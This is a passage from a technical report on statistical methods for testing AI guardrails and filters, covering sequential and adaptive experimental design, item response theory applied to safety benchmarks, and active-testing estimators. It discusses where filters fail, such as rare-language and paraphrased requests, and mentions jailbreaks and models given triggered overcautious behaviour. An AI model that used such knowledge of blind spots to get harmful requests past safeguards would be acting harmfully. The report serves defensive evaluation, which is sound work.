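The rare language, where a first probe is worth 0.206 bits, shows what updating can save. If two of the first three probes fail, the evaluator is 99.9% sure that the miss rate is 40% and not 1%, and a fourth would bring only 0.0007 bits. That is about what a plain request offers, so the loop is ready to move elsewhere. (It moves this early only because the evaluator considered just two rates. Someone who thought 30% and 50% were also possible would have more to learn in that language.)

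### Fixed, greedy and lookahead designs

In a fixed design, the evaluator chooses all 200 probes before seeing any results. If the evaluator assigns 50 of them to the rare language, all 50 are run even when three would have been enough. The advantage is that several judges can work in parallel. At fifteen minutes per human judgement, 200 probes run one after another would take 50 hours.

The loop above is a greedy design, because each choice looks only at the next result. Huan and colleagues attribute its popularity to convenience, since it reuses the tools for designing a single experiment and works when nobody knows in advance how many experiments there will be. But the best next step can be a poor start to a longer plan. *Deep Adaptive Design* (Foster, Ivanova and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of cutting a line into three pieces that are as even as possible. A greedy chooser makes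 the first cut in the middle and ends up with one piece twice as long as each of the others. Someone planning both cuts would put them at one third and two thirds.

The same thing can happen when an evaluator tests a model with its guardrail on and off. Suppose a filter is equally likely to block every request of some kind or none, and the model behind it would refuse half of these requests unaided. The evaluator sees only the final answer and can make two runs. A run with the filter on gives an average of 0.31 bits of information about the filter. A harmful answer proves that the filter doesn't block these requests, while a refusal could have come from either the filter or the model. A run with the filter off gives no information about the filter by itself. The greedy rule therefore keeps the filter on, tries a second request if the first is refused, and gains 0.55 bits on average.

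A better plan first sends a request with the filter off. If the model complies, the evaluator repeats the request with the filter on, which settles the question. If the model refuses, the evaluator tries a different request with the filter on. This plan gains 0.66 bits on average, even though its first step has a greedy score of zero.

Lookahead finds such plans by scoring a probe together with the best choices that could follow each of its results. *Sequential Bayesian optimal experimental design via approximate dynamic programming* (2016) sets this out as dynamic programming, which works backwards from the last experiment, and treats the greedy rule as a truncated version. *Bayesian Sequential Optimal Experimental Design for Nonlinear Models* (2021) describes a fixed design as a policy whose choices ignore the results, which makes it a restricted case too. So if the surrogate is right,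 neither a greedy nor a fixed design can beat the best full plan on average.

Looking more than one step ahead takes far more computation than greedy selection. With a pool of 10,000 requests, greedy selection needs 10,000 scores per probe. Looking two steps ahead takes about 200 million, because the pool must be rescored after each possible result of each candidate, and looking three steps ahead takes about four trillion. Greedy choice is often good enough, and *Myopic Bayesian Design of Experiments via Posterior Sampling and Probabilistic Programming* (2018) proves that under certain conditions a one-step method is competitive with the globally optimal policy.

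### A policy trained in advance

Deep adaptive design moves the computation to before the test. Foster and colleagues train a neural network that takes the probes and results so far and outputs the next probe. Training uses simulated tests only:

1. Draw a setting $\theta_0$ of the surrogate from current beliefs.
2. Let the network choose a probe, simulate its result under $\theta_0$, add both to the history, and repeat for the whole length of the test.
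3. Draw $L$ other settings and measure how much better $\theta_0$ explains the finished history $h$ than the settings do on average.
4. Adjust the network to raise this score, and start again.

The score in step 3 is

$$\log \frac{p(h \mid \theta_0)}{\frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{\ell=0}^{L} p(h \mid \theta_\ell)}.$$

The score's average is a lower bound on the information expected from the whole test, so training rewards probes that make later ones more informative. The score cannot exceed $\log(L+1)$, where $L$ is the number of comparison settings per simulated test. Training therefore needs at least 1,023 comparison settings per simulated test for the score to reach 10 bits.

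Foster and colleagues tested this on the task of locating two hidden signal sources with 30 measurements. The network's choices yielded between 10.9 and 12.4 nats of information (a nat is 1.44 bits), while a fixed design and a greedy method each yielded about 8.9. The network took 0.05 seconds to make all 30 choices, and the greedy method took 8,963 seconds. In a second task, 20 questions about whether a person prefers money now or later, the network's choices yielded about 5.1 nats, a specialised greedy method 4.5 and a fixed design 2.5.

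The greedy methods had to approximate the updated probabilities after each result, and Foster and colleagues suggest that poor approximations, rather than the network's planning ahead, account for part of that lead. In a third task, where four observations track the spread of an infection, the fixed design yielded 2.02 nats of information, the greedy one 2.08 and the network 2.11.

Speed matters less for guardrails than for surveys. The greedy method took about five minutes per choice, which is tolerable if a human judge needs fifteen minutes for each result but would take up most of the time in a fully automated test. The training also fits poorly with a fixed pool of requests, because it adjusts probes by small continuous steps and there is no small step from one written request to another. *Active Inference with People* (2026) notes this limitation and points to newer methods for choosing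 from a fixed bank of questions.

A trained network also keeps choosing probes based on the surrogate it was trained on, even when the real results don't match it. *Step-DAD* (2025) partly corrects this by retraining the policy periodically during the experiment, which requires some computation between probes.

| Design | Computation before the test | Computation per probe | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
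| Fixed | Choose all 200 probes | None | Cannot react to results |
| Greedy | Fit the surrogate | Refit, then 10,000 scores | Undervalues probes that pay off later |
| Two-step lookahead | Fit the surrogate | Refit, then about 200 million scores | Each further step costs 20,000 times more |
| Trained policy | Many simulated tests | One pass through a network | Hard to train on a fixed pool of requests |

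### Choosing a batch

Most evaluators compromise by running probes in batches, say ten at a time, and updating the surrogate between batches. Simply taking the ten highest-scoring requests would fill the first batch entirely with the rare language, because all 100 requests in that language start tied for the highest score. The same would happen with a batch of 100.

The gains from the ten probes overlap, as those from two probes did. Their scores sum to 2.06 bits, but together the probes would yield only 0.90 bits. The difference of 1.16 bits is the total correlation of the results, which *Scalable Batch Acquisition for Deep Bayesian Active Learning* (2023) shows is exactly the gap between the summed and joint scores.

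Kirsch, van Amersfoort and Gal (2019), in *BatchBALD*, score the batch jointly instead:

$$I(y_1,\dots,y_b;\theta) = H(y_1,\dots,y_b) - \mathbb{E}_\theta\left[\sum_{i=1}^{b} H(y_i \mid \theta)\right].$$

The first term counts information shared between results only once. Comparing every possible batch is impractical because there are about $3 \times 10^{33}$ ways to pick ten requests from 10,000. Kirsch and colleagues instead build the batch one probe at a time, always adding the one that raises the joint score most. They prove that this batch scores at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the best possible joint score. In the rare language, the first probe adds 0.206 bits, the second 0.171 and the ninth 0.030. If the evaluator were also unsure whether another group's miss rate is 10% or 1%, a first probe in that group would add 0.032 bits, so the method would choose it as the ninth probe instead.

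Ignoring overlap can do a lot of harm. Kirsch and colleagues built a pool of handwritten digits with three slightly different copies of each image, then chose batches of ten images to train a classifier. Choosing the images with the highest individual scores did worse than choosing at random, while the joint score still worked. On the ordinary digits, without the added copies, the joint score needed a median of 200 labelled images to reach 95% accuracy, and the highest individual scores needed 250. Attack pools full of paraphrases and shared templates look more like the pool with copies.

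For a batch of ten with 1,000 sampled settings, joint scoring takes up to about $2 \times 10^{11}$ operations, compared with $10^7$ for ranking individual scores. For larger batches, Kirsch and colleagues sample the joint results instead of listing them all. *Big Batch Bayesian Active Learning by Considering Predictive Probabilities* (2025) reports that the joint score can still pick near-identical points where results are noisy. Picking such points may waste labels when training a classifier, but an evaluator estimating a miss rate has good reason to repeat noisy probes within a group.

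### Computerized adaptive testing

School and professional examiners have used a simple version of the sequential loop for decades. In computerized adaptive testing, each answer determines the difficulty of the next question. The surrogate is an item response model, where an item is one test question and the test taker has a single unknown ability $\theta$. For safety tests, the item is a request and the test taker is a model or guardrail. The two-parameter version gives the probability of a safe response as

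$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}.$$

The difficulty $b$ is the ability at which a model has a 50% chance of responding safely. The discrimination $a$ controls how sharply that chance rises with ability. Both come from a calibration stage in which many other models answer every item. During the test, only the estimate of the model's ability $\theta$ changes, which makes this the simplest complete case of sequential design.

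Items are ranked by Fisher information, which measures how precisely a result pins down $\theta$. A small change in ability changes $P$ at the rate $aP(1-P)$, while the pass/fail result has variance $P(1-P)$. Dividing the squared rate by the variance gives

$$I(\theta) = a^2 P(1-P).$$

With $a = 2$, an item at $P = 0.5$ provides 1.0 unit of information and one at $P = 0.95$ provides 0.19, so it takes about five of the easier items to match one at $P = 0.5$. If $a$ were zero, every result would be a coin toss and provide no information, as with a probe from a group already known to fail half the time.

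The test begins with a guess, usually $\theta = 0$ with a standard error of 1. Suppose the first item has $a = 2$ and $b = 0$, and the response is safe. The estimate rises to 0.52 and the standard error falls to 0.75. The next item should therefore be harder, and if the response to one with $b = 0.5$ is unsafe, the estimate drops back to 0.16 with a standard error of 0.59. After $n$ items the standard error is roughly

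$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + \sum_{j=1}^{n} I_j}},$$

where the 1 stands for the initial guess. Ten items at $P = 0.5$ would bring it to 0.30, while ten at $P = 0.95$ would leave it at 0.59.

Rainforth and colleagues point out that Fisher information depends on the parameter the experimenter is trying to learn, so users have to plug in an estimate. Expected information gain avoids this problem. If the estimated ability is 0 but the true ability is 2, an item with $a = 2$ and $b = 0$ appears to have Fisher information of 1.0 when it has only 0.07. Early choices can therefore be poor, though responses to the first few items usually correct the estimate.

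In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) applied the method to language models. They calibrated items on 102 models and then tested six others at many points during training. They also estimated ability from randomly chosen items, to separate the effect of the response model from the effect of choosing items adaptively.

| Ten items per benchmark | Error in predicted rank | Fluctuation between training steps |
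|---|---|---|
| Random items, raw accuracy | 20.0 | 29.0 |
| Random items, estimated ability | 14.1 | 18.2 |
| Adaptive items, estimated ability | 10.1 | 10.7 |

The error in rank is the distance between a model's predicted rank and its true rank on a different benchmark for the same skill. With 500 items, the errors were 9.1, 8.4 and 8.3, so adaptive choice no longer helped much with rank, though it still halved the fluctuation. Hofmann and colleagues also found that an adaptive test of 100 items contained an average of 0.01 mislabelled questions, compared with 0.75 in a random one, because mislabelled questions are poor at separating strong models from weak ones.

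### Adaptive tests of safety

Two studies in 2026 applied this to safety benchmarks. Both tested language models with whatever refusal training they had, and neither tested a separate filter. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) used six benchmarks and repeatedly held out ten models from calibration. It measured agreement between a short test and the full benchmark by rank correlation, where 1 means both rank the models in the same order. The table shows how many adaptively chosen items it took for agreement to first reach 0.90, and the agreement from the same number of randomly chosen items.

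| Benchmark | Models | Items in full | Adaptive items | Agreement, adaptive | Agreement, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 82 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 77 | 1,000 | 51 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| HarmBench | 77 | 400 | 17 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 77 | 100 | 20 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| WMDP (biology) | 29 | 1,273 | 78 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| SafetyBench | 29 | 11,435 | Over 3,000 (0.90 not reached) | 0.82 | 0.97 |

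Spagliardi and colleagues report that, where adaptive selection reached an agreement of 0.90, it saved 80% to 99.9% compared with running the full benchmark. A random sample also provides most of that saving. On AIR-Bench, 38 random items already gave an agreement of 0.93, against 0.94 for 38 adaptive ones. The advantage of adaptive selection lasted longest on the Anthropic and WMDP sets, but even there it had fallen to 0.01 by about 250 items. On SafetyBench, random selection was the first method to reach 0.90, with about 556 items. An evaluator with 200 probes for one benchmark would often improve the ranking only slightly by choosing them adaptively.

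A developer testing a single guardrail usually wants its score rather than a ranking. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) measured the error in predicted scores, using eight benchmarks with 5,255 items and up to 192 models, a quarter of them held out. On three of the benchmarks (HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard), about ten adaptively chosen items gave 18% to 34% less error than ten random ones. Since the error from random selection shrinks with the square root of the sample size, ten adaptive items were about as accurate as roughly 15 to 23 random ones. With 25 items, the advantage fell to between 4% and 21%. With 50, random selection matched or beat adaptive selection on five of the eight benchmarks.

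Calibration can be misleading when there are few models. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models into halves, picked the 25 most discriminating AdvBench items in one half, and refitted them in the other. The items kept only 28% of their apparent discrimination, because an item can rank highly by chance. Priors that pull extreme values towards typical ones raised the figure to 68%.

Calibration also costs money. In *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items*, Balkır, Pernthaller and colleagues (2026) extended adaptive testing to continuous scores, such as a judge's rating, and ranked models using about 2% of the items, but they estimate that the savings cover the cost of calibration only after about 70 further model evaluations. They also found that reusing one fixed set of "best" items can misrank new models that come from different families than the calibration models. On both scorings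 of TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answering, the fixed set put such models in roughly reverse order, while adaptive selection still ranked them reasonably well.

### A guardrail with one hole

All of this assumes that a single ability explains the results, which is doubtful for safety. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues estimated each model's ability separately on the eight benchmarks and found that one common factor explained only 47% of the variation. Three factors, which they call refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, explained 77%. By all of their criteria, one factor was too few, but the criteria differed on whether two were enough. Models that did well at refusing harmful requests in HarmBench tended to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look dangerous. Averaging the two scores therefore partly cancels out the differences between models,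 and choosing better items does not fix this.

An isolated hole is a harder problem because it can exist within one benchmark and one kind of harm. Suppose the evaluator calibrates the pool of 10,000 requests on earlier guardrails, nearly all of which blocked the rare language. The response model would then predict, from the new filter's results elsewhere, a 99.5% chance that it blocks each rare-language request. If every item has $a = 2$, each of these requests has an information of 0.02. Each paraphrased request, which the filter blocks 95% of the time, has an information of 0.19. There are 900 paraphrased requests, so all 200 probes go to them.

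The results would look fine, because about ten of the 200 probes would fail, as predicted, and the standard error of the ability estimate would fall to 0.16. The evaluator would expect about 90 failures in the pool (0.9%), but there are actually 130 (1.3%). The adaptive test had no chance of finding a failure in the rare language, while 200 random probes would have had a 55% chance of finding at least one.

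Preprocessing can make this worse. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, like many users of these models, drop items on which every calibration model behaved the same way, because those items don't distinguish the calibration models. But the evaluator most needs to run a request that every earlier guardrail blocks and the new one lets through. The preference for discriminating items, which kept mislabelled questions out of Hofmann and colleagues' tests, can also exclude such a request because it didn't distinguish the earlier guardrails.

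Adding more abilities to the response model helps only if some calibration guardrails shared the weakness, since otherwise it doesn't show up in the calibration data. A person-fit check is more promising. It measures how improbable a test taker's pattern of results is, given its estimated ability. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues instructed models to be unusually cautious either in their weakest category of harm or when a trigger phrase appeared. The check caught at least 80% of such runs under every wording of the instruction, with a false alarm rate of 10%. But those models answered all 196 items, and the check cannot detect a failure on a request the evaluator didn't run.

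The evaluator therefore has to choose some probes without using the information score. One option is to spread them across difficulty levels. For Spagliardi and colleagues' fixed subsets of SafetyBench, this raised agreement from 0.68 to 0.84 with 68 items, but it lowered agreement slightly on several other benchmarks. Spreading probes this way can also miss a narrow weakness. Setting quotas for known groups is more direct. Ten probes in the rare language would find about four failures, a result with a chance of about one in eight million if the response model were right. If the evaluator doesn't know that the language matters, these probes have to be chosen at random, and 50 random probes would have only an 18% chance of finding a failure in that language.

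## Active testing: uneven sampling with an unbiased estimate

Quotas for hard groups push the raw share of failures above the filter's true failure rate, as in the earlier example with twenty probes in the rarely tested language. A bigger budget would not correct this bias, because every further probe comes from the same skewed selection.

Active testing selects probes unevenly, then corrects the estimate for that unevenness. The evaluator draws each probe at random with unequal probabilities, records the probability, and gives less weight to results from probes that were more likely to be drawn. The usual form of the correction comes from Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*. They looked at the 15 most-cited papers building on a well-known method for choosing which images to label, and found that two mentioned the bias from uneven selection and none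 corrected it. Leaving the bias uncorrected can be harmless or even useful when training a neural network, because it partly cancels the network's overfitting, but testing involves no overfitting for it to cancel.

### Weights that undo the selection

Let the loss $\ell$ be 1 if a probe fails and 0 if it passes. With a pool of $N$ candidates and a budget of $M$ probes, the levelled unbiased risk estimator (LURE) is

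$$\hat R = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} v_m \ell_m, \qquad v_m = 1 + c_m\left(\frac{u_m}{q_m} - 1\right),$$

where $q_m$ is the chance with which the evaluator drew the $m$-th probe from the candidates still left, $u_m$ is the chance that uniform sampling would have given it, and $c_m$ adjusts for the size of the pool.

At that point $N-m+1$ candidates remain, so $u_m = 1/(N-m+1)$. If the probe's actual chance of being picked equals $u_m$, the bracket is zero and the weight is 1. If the evaluator made the probe seven times as likely to be picked as under uniform sampling, the fraction is one seventh and the weight falls well below 1.

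The factor $c_m = (N-M)/(N-m)$ accounts for sampling without replacement. For 200 probes from a pool of 10,000, it ranges from 0.98 to 1 and has little effect. As the budget approaches the size of the pool, the factor shrinks the corrections, until every weight is 1 and the estimate is the plain average over all the requests.

The formula comes from a simpler idea. Before the $m$-th draw, the evaluator already knows the losses of $m-1$ probes. The new loss, divided by its chance, estimates the total loss of everything still in the pool. Adding the two parts gives an estimate of the pool average:

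$$a_m = \frac{1}{N}\left(\sum_{t=1}^{m-1}\ell_t + \frac{\ell_m}{q_m}\right).$$

Each $a_m$ is correct on average whatever happened before, so the chances of picking each probe can depend on earlier results. A simple average of the $a_m$ would also be unbiased, but it would give early probes more weight. Even under uniform sampling, the first of 200 probes would have a weight of 1.02 and the last 0.98. LURE instead uses a weighted average of the $a_m$ that makes the expected weight 1 at every position, and Farquhar and colleagues prove that this lowers the variance under a mild condition.

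The proof requires every remaining candidate to have some chance of selection. If the evaluator never samples the rare language, the estimate leaves out its 40 failures and averages 0.9% instead of 1.3%. A rule that always takes the highest-scoring candidate violates this requirement at every step. Farquhar and colleagues suggest turning the scores into selection probabilities, or picking uniformly at random a fixed share of the time and following the rule otherwise.

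### The best chances

Any positive chances give an unbiased estimate, so the evaluator can choose the ones that make it most precise. The algebra is easiest for sampling with replacement, where the same request may come up twice and each loss has the weight $1/(Nq_i)$. The variance of the estimate is then

$$\frac{1}{M}\left(\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\ell_i^2}{q_i} - R^2\right),$$

where $R$ is the true pool average. Only the sum depends on the chances, which must add up to 1. Raising $q_i$ slightly lowers the sum at the rate $\ell_i^2/q_i^2$. At the optimum this rate must be the same for every candidate, since otherwise the evaluator could gain by shifting some chance from one to another. The best $q_i$ is therefore proportional to the size of the loss, $|\ell_i|$.

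For the filter, this means sampling each of the 130 failing requests with probability 1/130 and never sampling the others. The first probe then always fails, and its weight of 130/10,000 makes the estimate exactly 1.3%. Farquhar and colleagues prove that LURE's estimate is also exact under this kind of sampling, for any number of probes. An evaluator can't sample this way in practice, because it requires already knowing which requests fail.

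In practice a surrogate supplies only probabilities. The natural step is to make each chance proportional to the expected loss, which is what Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021), in *Active Testing*, recommend. Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Active Testing*, point out that the variance contains the square of the loss, so the surrogate should predict the square, and the chance should be proportional to the square root of that prediction:

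$$q_i \propto \sqrt{\mathbb{E}[\ell_i^2]}.$$

The expected size of the loss is thus its root mean square. For pass/fail results, $\ell^2 = \ell$, so the chance of choosing a request is proportional to $\sqrt{p_i}$, where $p_i$ is its predicted probability of failure. A request that fails 40% of the time should be about nine times as likely to be chosen as one that fails 0.5% of the time, although it is 80 times as likely to fail.

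The square root makes a big difference. If the chances were proportional to $p_i$ itself, the variance would be $(R - R^2)/M$, the same as for uniform sampling, so the predictions would gain nothing. Only 69 probes would go to plain requests, and a single failure among them would move the estimate by 1.3 percentage points.

### The surrogate version

Kossen and colleagues put the pieces together as a loop:

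1. Fit the surrogate to whatever results are available.
2. Turn its predictions into a chance for every remaining candidate.
3. Draw one at random, run it and judge it.
4. Record the loss and the weight, refit the surrogate if that is affordable, and repeat.
5. When the budget runs out, report the weighted average.

They also give every candidate at least a fifth of its chance under uniform sampling, so no weight can rise much above 5. Ashouritaklimi and colleagues instead mix in a little uniform sampling, using $(1-\varepsilon)q_i + \varepsilon/n$ for a small $\varepsilon$, where $n$ is the number of candidates left. Both methods limit the damage from an overconfident surrogate, but neither can correct badly chosen probabilities.

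This loop resembles the greedy design of the previous section but favours different probes. For example, sampling a group known to fail exactly half the time gives no information about its failure rate, but active testing still samples it heavily. It does so because the weighted average uses only judged results, so variation within a group adds to the variance of the average even when the evaluator already knows the group's rate. In an experiment on pictures of clothing, Kossen and colleagues found that choosing by mutual information did worse than choosing by the raw entropy of the prediction.

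With small ensembles of neural networks as surrogates, active testing matched the precision of uniform sampling using about a quarter of the labels on two easier image sets and about half on a harder set with 100 classes. The gain was similar for estimating accuracy, a pass/fail measure, even though the sampling probabilities were based on the expected loss rather than its square root. The floor on these probabilities may have helped by keeping them more even than the predicted losses.

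The choice of surrogate strongly affected the results. When a network trained on only 250 images served as its own surrogate, active testing did worse than uniform sampling, because the network assigned high confidence to many of its mistakes. A random forest, which takes much less compute, did best on that task, and Kossen and colleagues attribute this to its making different mistakes. This is a reason not to rely on a guardrail filter's own confidence score to choose test inputs, since the requests it misjudges with high confidence would have the lowest chance of selection.

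### What it gains for the filter

Suppose the evaluator knows each group's miss rate and samples with replacement, with chances proportional to the square root of that rate.

| Group | Chance compared with uniform | Expected probes | Expected failures | Weight of each failure | Weighted failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.78 | 141 | 0.71 | 1.27 | 0.9 |
| Paraphrased | 2.48 | 45 | 2.23 | 0.40 | 0.9 |
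| Rarely tested language | 7.02 | 14 | 5.62 | 0.14 | 0.8 |
| Total | | 200 | 8.56 | | 2.6 |

The raw share of failures would be 4.3%, but the weighted failures come to 2.6 in 200, or 1.3%, as they should. The average of $\sqrt{p_i}$ over the pool is $0.9 \times 0.0707 + 0.09 \times 0.2236 + 0.01 \times 0.6325 = 0.0901$, and the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.0901^2 - 0.013^2}{200}} \approx 0.0063.$$

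So the standard error falls from 0.80 to 0.63 percentage points. Uniform sampling would need about 320 probes to match that. This moderate gain is the most that sampling probabilities based only on these three groups can achieve with this estimator. It assumes known miss rates, which a real evaluator would have to estimate first. Sampling with replacement loses little precision here, because only about three of the 200 draws would repeat an earlier request. Mixing in 10% uniform sampling raises the standard error by less than 0.001 percentage points.

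The plain requests limit the gain. They contain 45 of the 130 failures, and the evaluator doesn't know which of the 9,000 plain requests those are. About half of all evaluations run this way would find no plain failure, and each one found adds 0.64 points to the estimate. A more accurate surrogate would help much more than a better formula. If it could place 40 of those 45 failures within a group of 400 suspicious requests, the standard error would fall to 0.41 points, which uniform sampling would need about 750 probes to match.

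An evaluator who knows only the groups can do just as well with fixed quotas. If the evaluator draws 144 plain requests, 45 paraphrased ones and 11 in the rare language, then weights each group's failure rate by its share of the pool, the standard error is 0.62 points. Active testing does better when the surrogate can distinguish individual requests, or when the evaluator doesn't know the groups in advance.

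A second benefit of uneven sampling is that the test is less likely to miss every failure. A uniform test of this filter finds no failures about one time in 14, and the uneven test about one time in 6,000.

### Sampling for the guardrail's effect

The same theory applies to the difference a guardrail makes. None of the papers discussed here tests it that way, so what follows is this report's application of their results.

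Run each chosen request with the guardrail off and on, and replace the loss by the difference $D = B - A$, where $B$ is 1 if the unguarded run is harmful and $A$ is 1 if the guarded run is. $D$ is 1 when the guardrail prevents harm, −1 when it causes harm and 0 when nothing changes. LURE remains unbiased for losses that can be negative. Ashouritaklimi and colleagues show that the best chance at each step is then proportional to the absolute value of the loss, so with perfect foresight the whole budget would go to requests whose result changes. With a surrogate, the chance becomes

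$$q_i \propto \sqrt{\Pr(D_i \neq 0)}.$$

For an input filter, the surrogate can estimate this probability by predicting whether the model would comply without the filter and whether the filter would block the request.

Using the expected difference instead would be a mistake, because the rule would never sample a group in which the guardrail's good and bad effects cancel out. If a guardrail prevents harm in 10% of a group's requests and causes it in another 10%, the expected difference is zero, even though a fifth of the results change.

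Suppose the filter changes the result for 1% of plain requests, 30% of paraphrased ones and 40% of those in the rare language, always for the better. The figure for plain requests is low because the model refuses nearly all of them even without the filter. Overall, the filter then prevents harm in 4% of the pool. Two hundred runs make 100 pairs, and uniform sampling would estimate the effect with a standard error of 1.96 percentage points. The square-root rule would assign 34 pairs to paraphrased requests instead of 9, and 4 to the rare language instead of 1, reducing the standard error to 1.40 points. Uniform sampling would need 196 pairs to achieve the same precision.

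The best sampling chances for measuring the filter's effect can differ greatly from the best ones for measuring the failure rate. Suppose a jailbreak (a prompt written to get round a model's refusals) always gets past both the filter and the model. It should have the highest chance of being picked when measuring the failure rate, but almost none when measuring the filter's effect, because it works whether or not the filter is on.

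### Language models as fixed surrogates

Refitting a surrogate after every probe is impractical when the surrogate is a large language model. Berrada and colleagues therefore fit it only once, by putting labelled examples in its prompt. They used 50 randomly chosen examples for most tasks, which would be a quarter of a 200-probe budget. The surrogate then scores each candidate once, by how much its prediction disagrees with that of the model under test.

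The surrogate can also be much smaller than the target. Meta's Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters and Google's Gemma 3 with 4 billion both guided tests of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. Choosing inputs by the surrogate's uncertainty alone also worked well, so the target doesn't have to run on the whole pool beforehand. This matters for guardrails, where running the system may be the main cost.

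Across four text-classification tasks, four versions of the target, two surrogates and budgets of up to 400 labels, the median reduction in squared error compared with uniform sampling was 32%. Uniform sampling would need about 1.5 times as many labels to match that, and the typical gap between the estimate and the true value is about 18% smaller. The reduction for the filter in the worked example is 38%, which roughly agrees with these experiments.

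Results vary widely around the median. The table gives the squared error at 200 labels as a fraction of the error from uniform sampling, so values above 1 mean active testing did worse. These results are for the strongest target, the 70-billion-parameter model with examples in its prompt. The table also includes a fifth, harder task that Berrada and colleagues tested separately.

| Task | Llama 2 7B as surrogate | Llama 2 70B | Gemma 3 4B |
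|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of financial news | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 0.84 | 2.26 | 1.00 |
| Subjective or objective sentences | 1.20 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Hate speech | 1.18 | 1.05 | 0.93 |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 1.31 | 1.12 | 0.93 |

Wrong labels in the film-review data explain the 2.26. Gains were larger when the surrogate was stronger than the target. With the 70-billion-parameter model as surrogate and the 7-billion-parameter one as target, both given examples, squared error at 200 labels fell by 25% to 68% on these five tasks. A strong target makes fewer mistakes, and they are harder to predict. A good guardrail is a strong target in this sense. The table shows almost no gain on hate-speech detection, the task closest to a guardrail's job.

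Berrada and colleagues also tried averaging the surrogate's predicted losses over the whole pool, but this was usually much less accurate with such crude surrogates. LURE uses the surrogate only to set each input's chance of being sampled, so a poor surrogate makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it.

An evaluator who runs the test once also needs to know how far off the estimate might be. Berrada and colleagues propose a bootstrap, which resamples the weighted losses with replacement, averages each resample, and uses the variance of those averages to estimate the squared error. They put an approximate 95% interval around this estimate and report that it contains the true squared error 88% of the time overall. They also report about 94% for a strong majority of runs once they have at least 100 labels, which leaves out the unreliable early stage and the cases where the method failed.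 Both figures are for an interval around the squared error, so they don't measure how often an interval for the failure rate would contain the true failure rate.

The bootstrap also treats the weighted losses as independent, although each draw depends on earlier ones. Berrada and colleagues acknowledge that it therefore lacks a theoretical guarantee, and Ashouritaklimi and colleagues develop their own intervals in response.

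### Subtracting a prediction

LURE throws away part of what a good predictor offers. If the predictor has scored the whole pool, the evaluator knows its average predicted loss, and can check whether the drawn probes happened to look harder or easier than that. *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* subtracts this difference as a control variate, a noise-cancelling term that averages zero, like the one Coons and Huan take from a cheap model. Let $\tilde\ell_i$ be the predicted loss on request $i$ and $\tilde R$ its average over the pool. The estimate becomes

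$$\hat R(\lambda) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} v_m\left[\ell_m - \lambda(\tilde\ell_m - \tilde R)\right].$$

For any fixed $\lambda$, the estimate is unbiased even if the predictions are bad. With $\lambda = 0$, it equals the LURE estimate. With the best $\lambda$ and the same sampling probabilities, its variance is $1-\rho^2$ times LURE's, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the LURE estimate and the correction. A correlation of 0.9 would cut the variance by 81%, and one of 0.3 by only 9%.

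The best $\lambda$ depends on the sampling chances and can't be estimated from a single test, so Ashouritaklimi and colleagues offer substitutes. If the predicted losses vary about as much as the true ones, $\lambda = 1$ beats LURE when the correlation is above one half, and the more cautious $\lambda = 0.5$ does so when it is above one quarter. The evaluator can also aim for the $\lambda$ that makes the corrected losses as small as possible across the pool,

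$$\lambda^\dagger = \frac{\sum_i \ell_i(\tilde\ell_i - \tilde R)}{\sum_i (\tilde\ell_i - \tilde R)^2}.$$

The denominator is known, and the weighted results so far give an estimate of the numerator. In the experiments, this estimate was updated after every 100 labels because more frequent updates made the sampling unstable. Estimating $\lambda$ from the same results brings back a small bias, which shrinks as labels accumulate.

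The subtraction also changes the best sampling probabilities. They should now rise with the expected size of what remains after it, so a request that will probably fail no longer needs a higher probability if the predictor already marks it as failing.

Ashouritaklimi and colleagues tested the method on tables of numerical data and on images, with 500 labels and 1,000 repetitions. The table gives results for one dataset of each kind, with squared errors in millionths. The last column shows how often intervals meant to contain the true value 90% of the time did so on the images.

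| Method | Median squared error, metabolic data | Median squared error, images (CIFAR-10) | Coverage, images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform sampling | 410 | 1,300 | 83% |
| LURE | 14 | 2,500 | 68% |
| With subtraction, $\lambda = 1$ | 4.0 | 170 | 90% |
| With subtraction, $\lambda = 0.5$ | 11 | 100 | 90% |
| With subtraction, $\lambda$ estimated | 4.8 | 120 | 89% |

On the images, LURE did worse than uniform sampling because the surrogate predicted the losses poorly and the weights became erratic. Subtracting the surrogate's prediction from each loss left smaller values to weight, so the same errors in the sampling probabilities affected the estimate less. Separate comparisons showed that the new estimator and the new sampling rule each contributed to the improvement.

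The filter would benefit far less. Using each group's true miss rate as the prediction, with $\lambda = 1$, lowers the standard error only from 0.63 to 0.62 points. The losses in these experiments were continuous, and a good model could predict much of their variation. For the filter, predicting 0.5% for every plain request does not identify which 45 fail.

The intervals also assume that the estimate is roughly normally distributed, which holds for large samples. But with 200 probes of the filter, drawn by the square-root rule and weighted without any subtraction, about half the tests contain no plain failure, and in those tests the calculated standard error is typically about half its true value. An interval meant to cover the truth 95% of the time would do so only about 83% of the time.

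### Learning from earlier models

Factorized Active Querying bases its predictions on older models' results on the same questions. In *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees*, Wu, Nair and Candès (2026) describe each model by a short list of numbers $u$ and each question by another list $v$. These lists are fitted so that a logistic function of $u \cdot v$ gives the chance of a correct answer, which is close to an item response model with several abilities. The question lists then stay fixed, while a new model's $u$ starts at the average for the older models and is updated after each answer.

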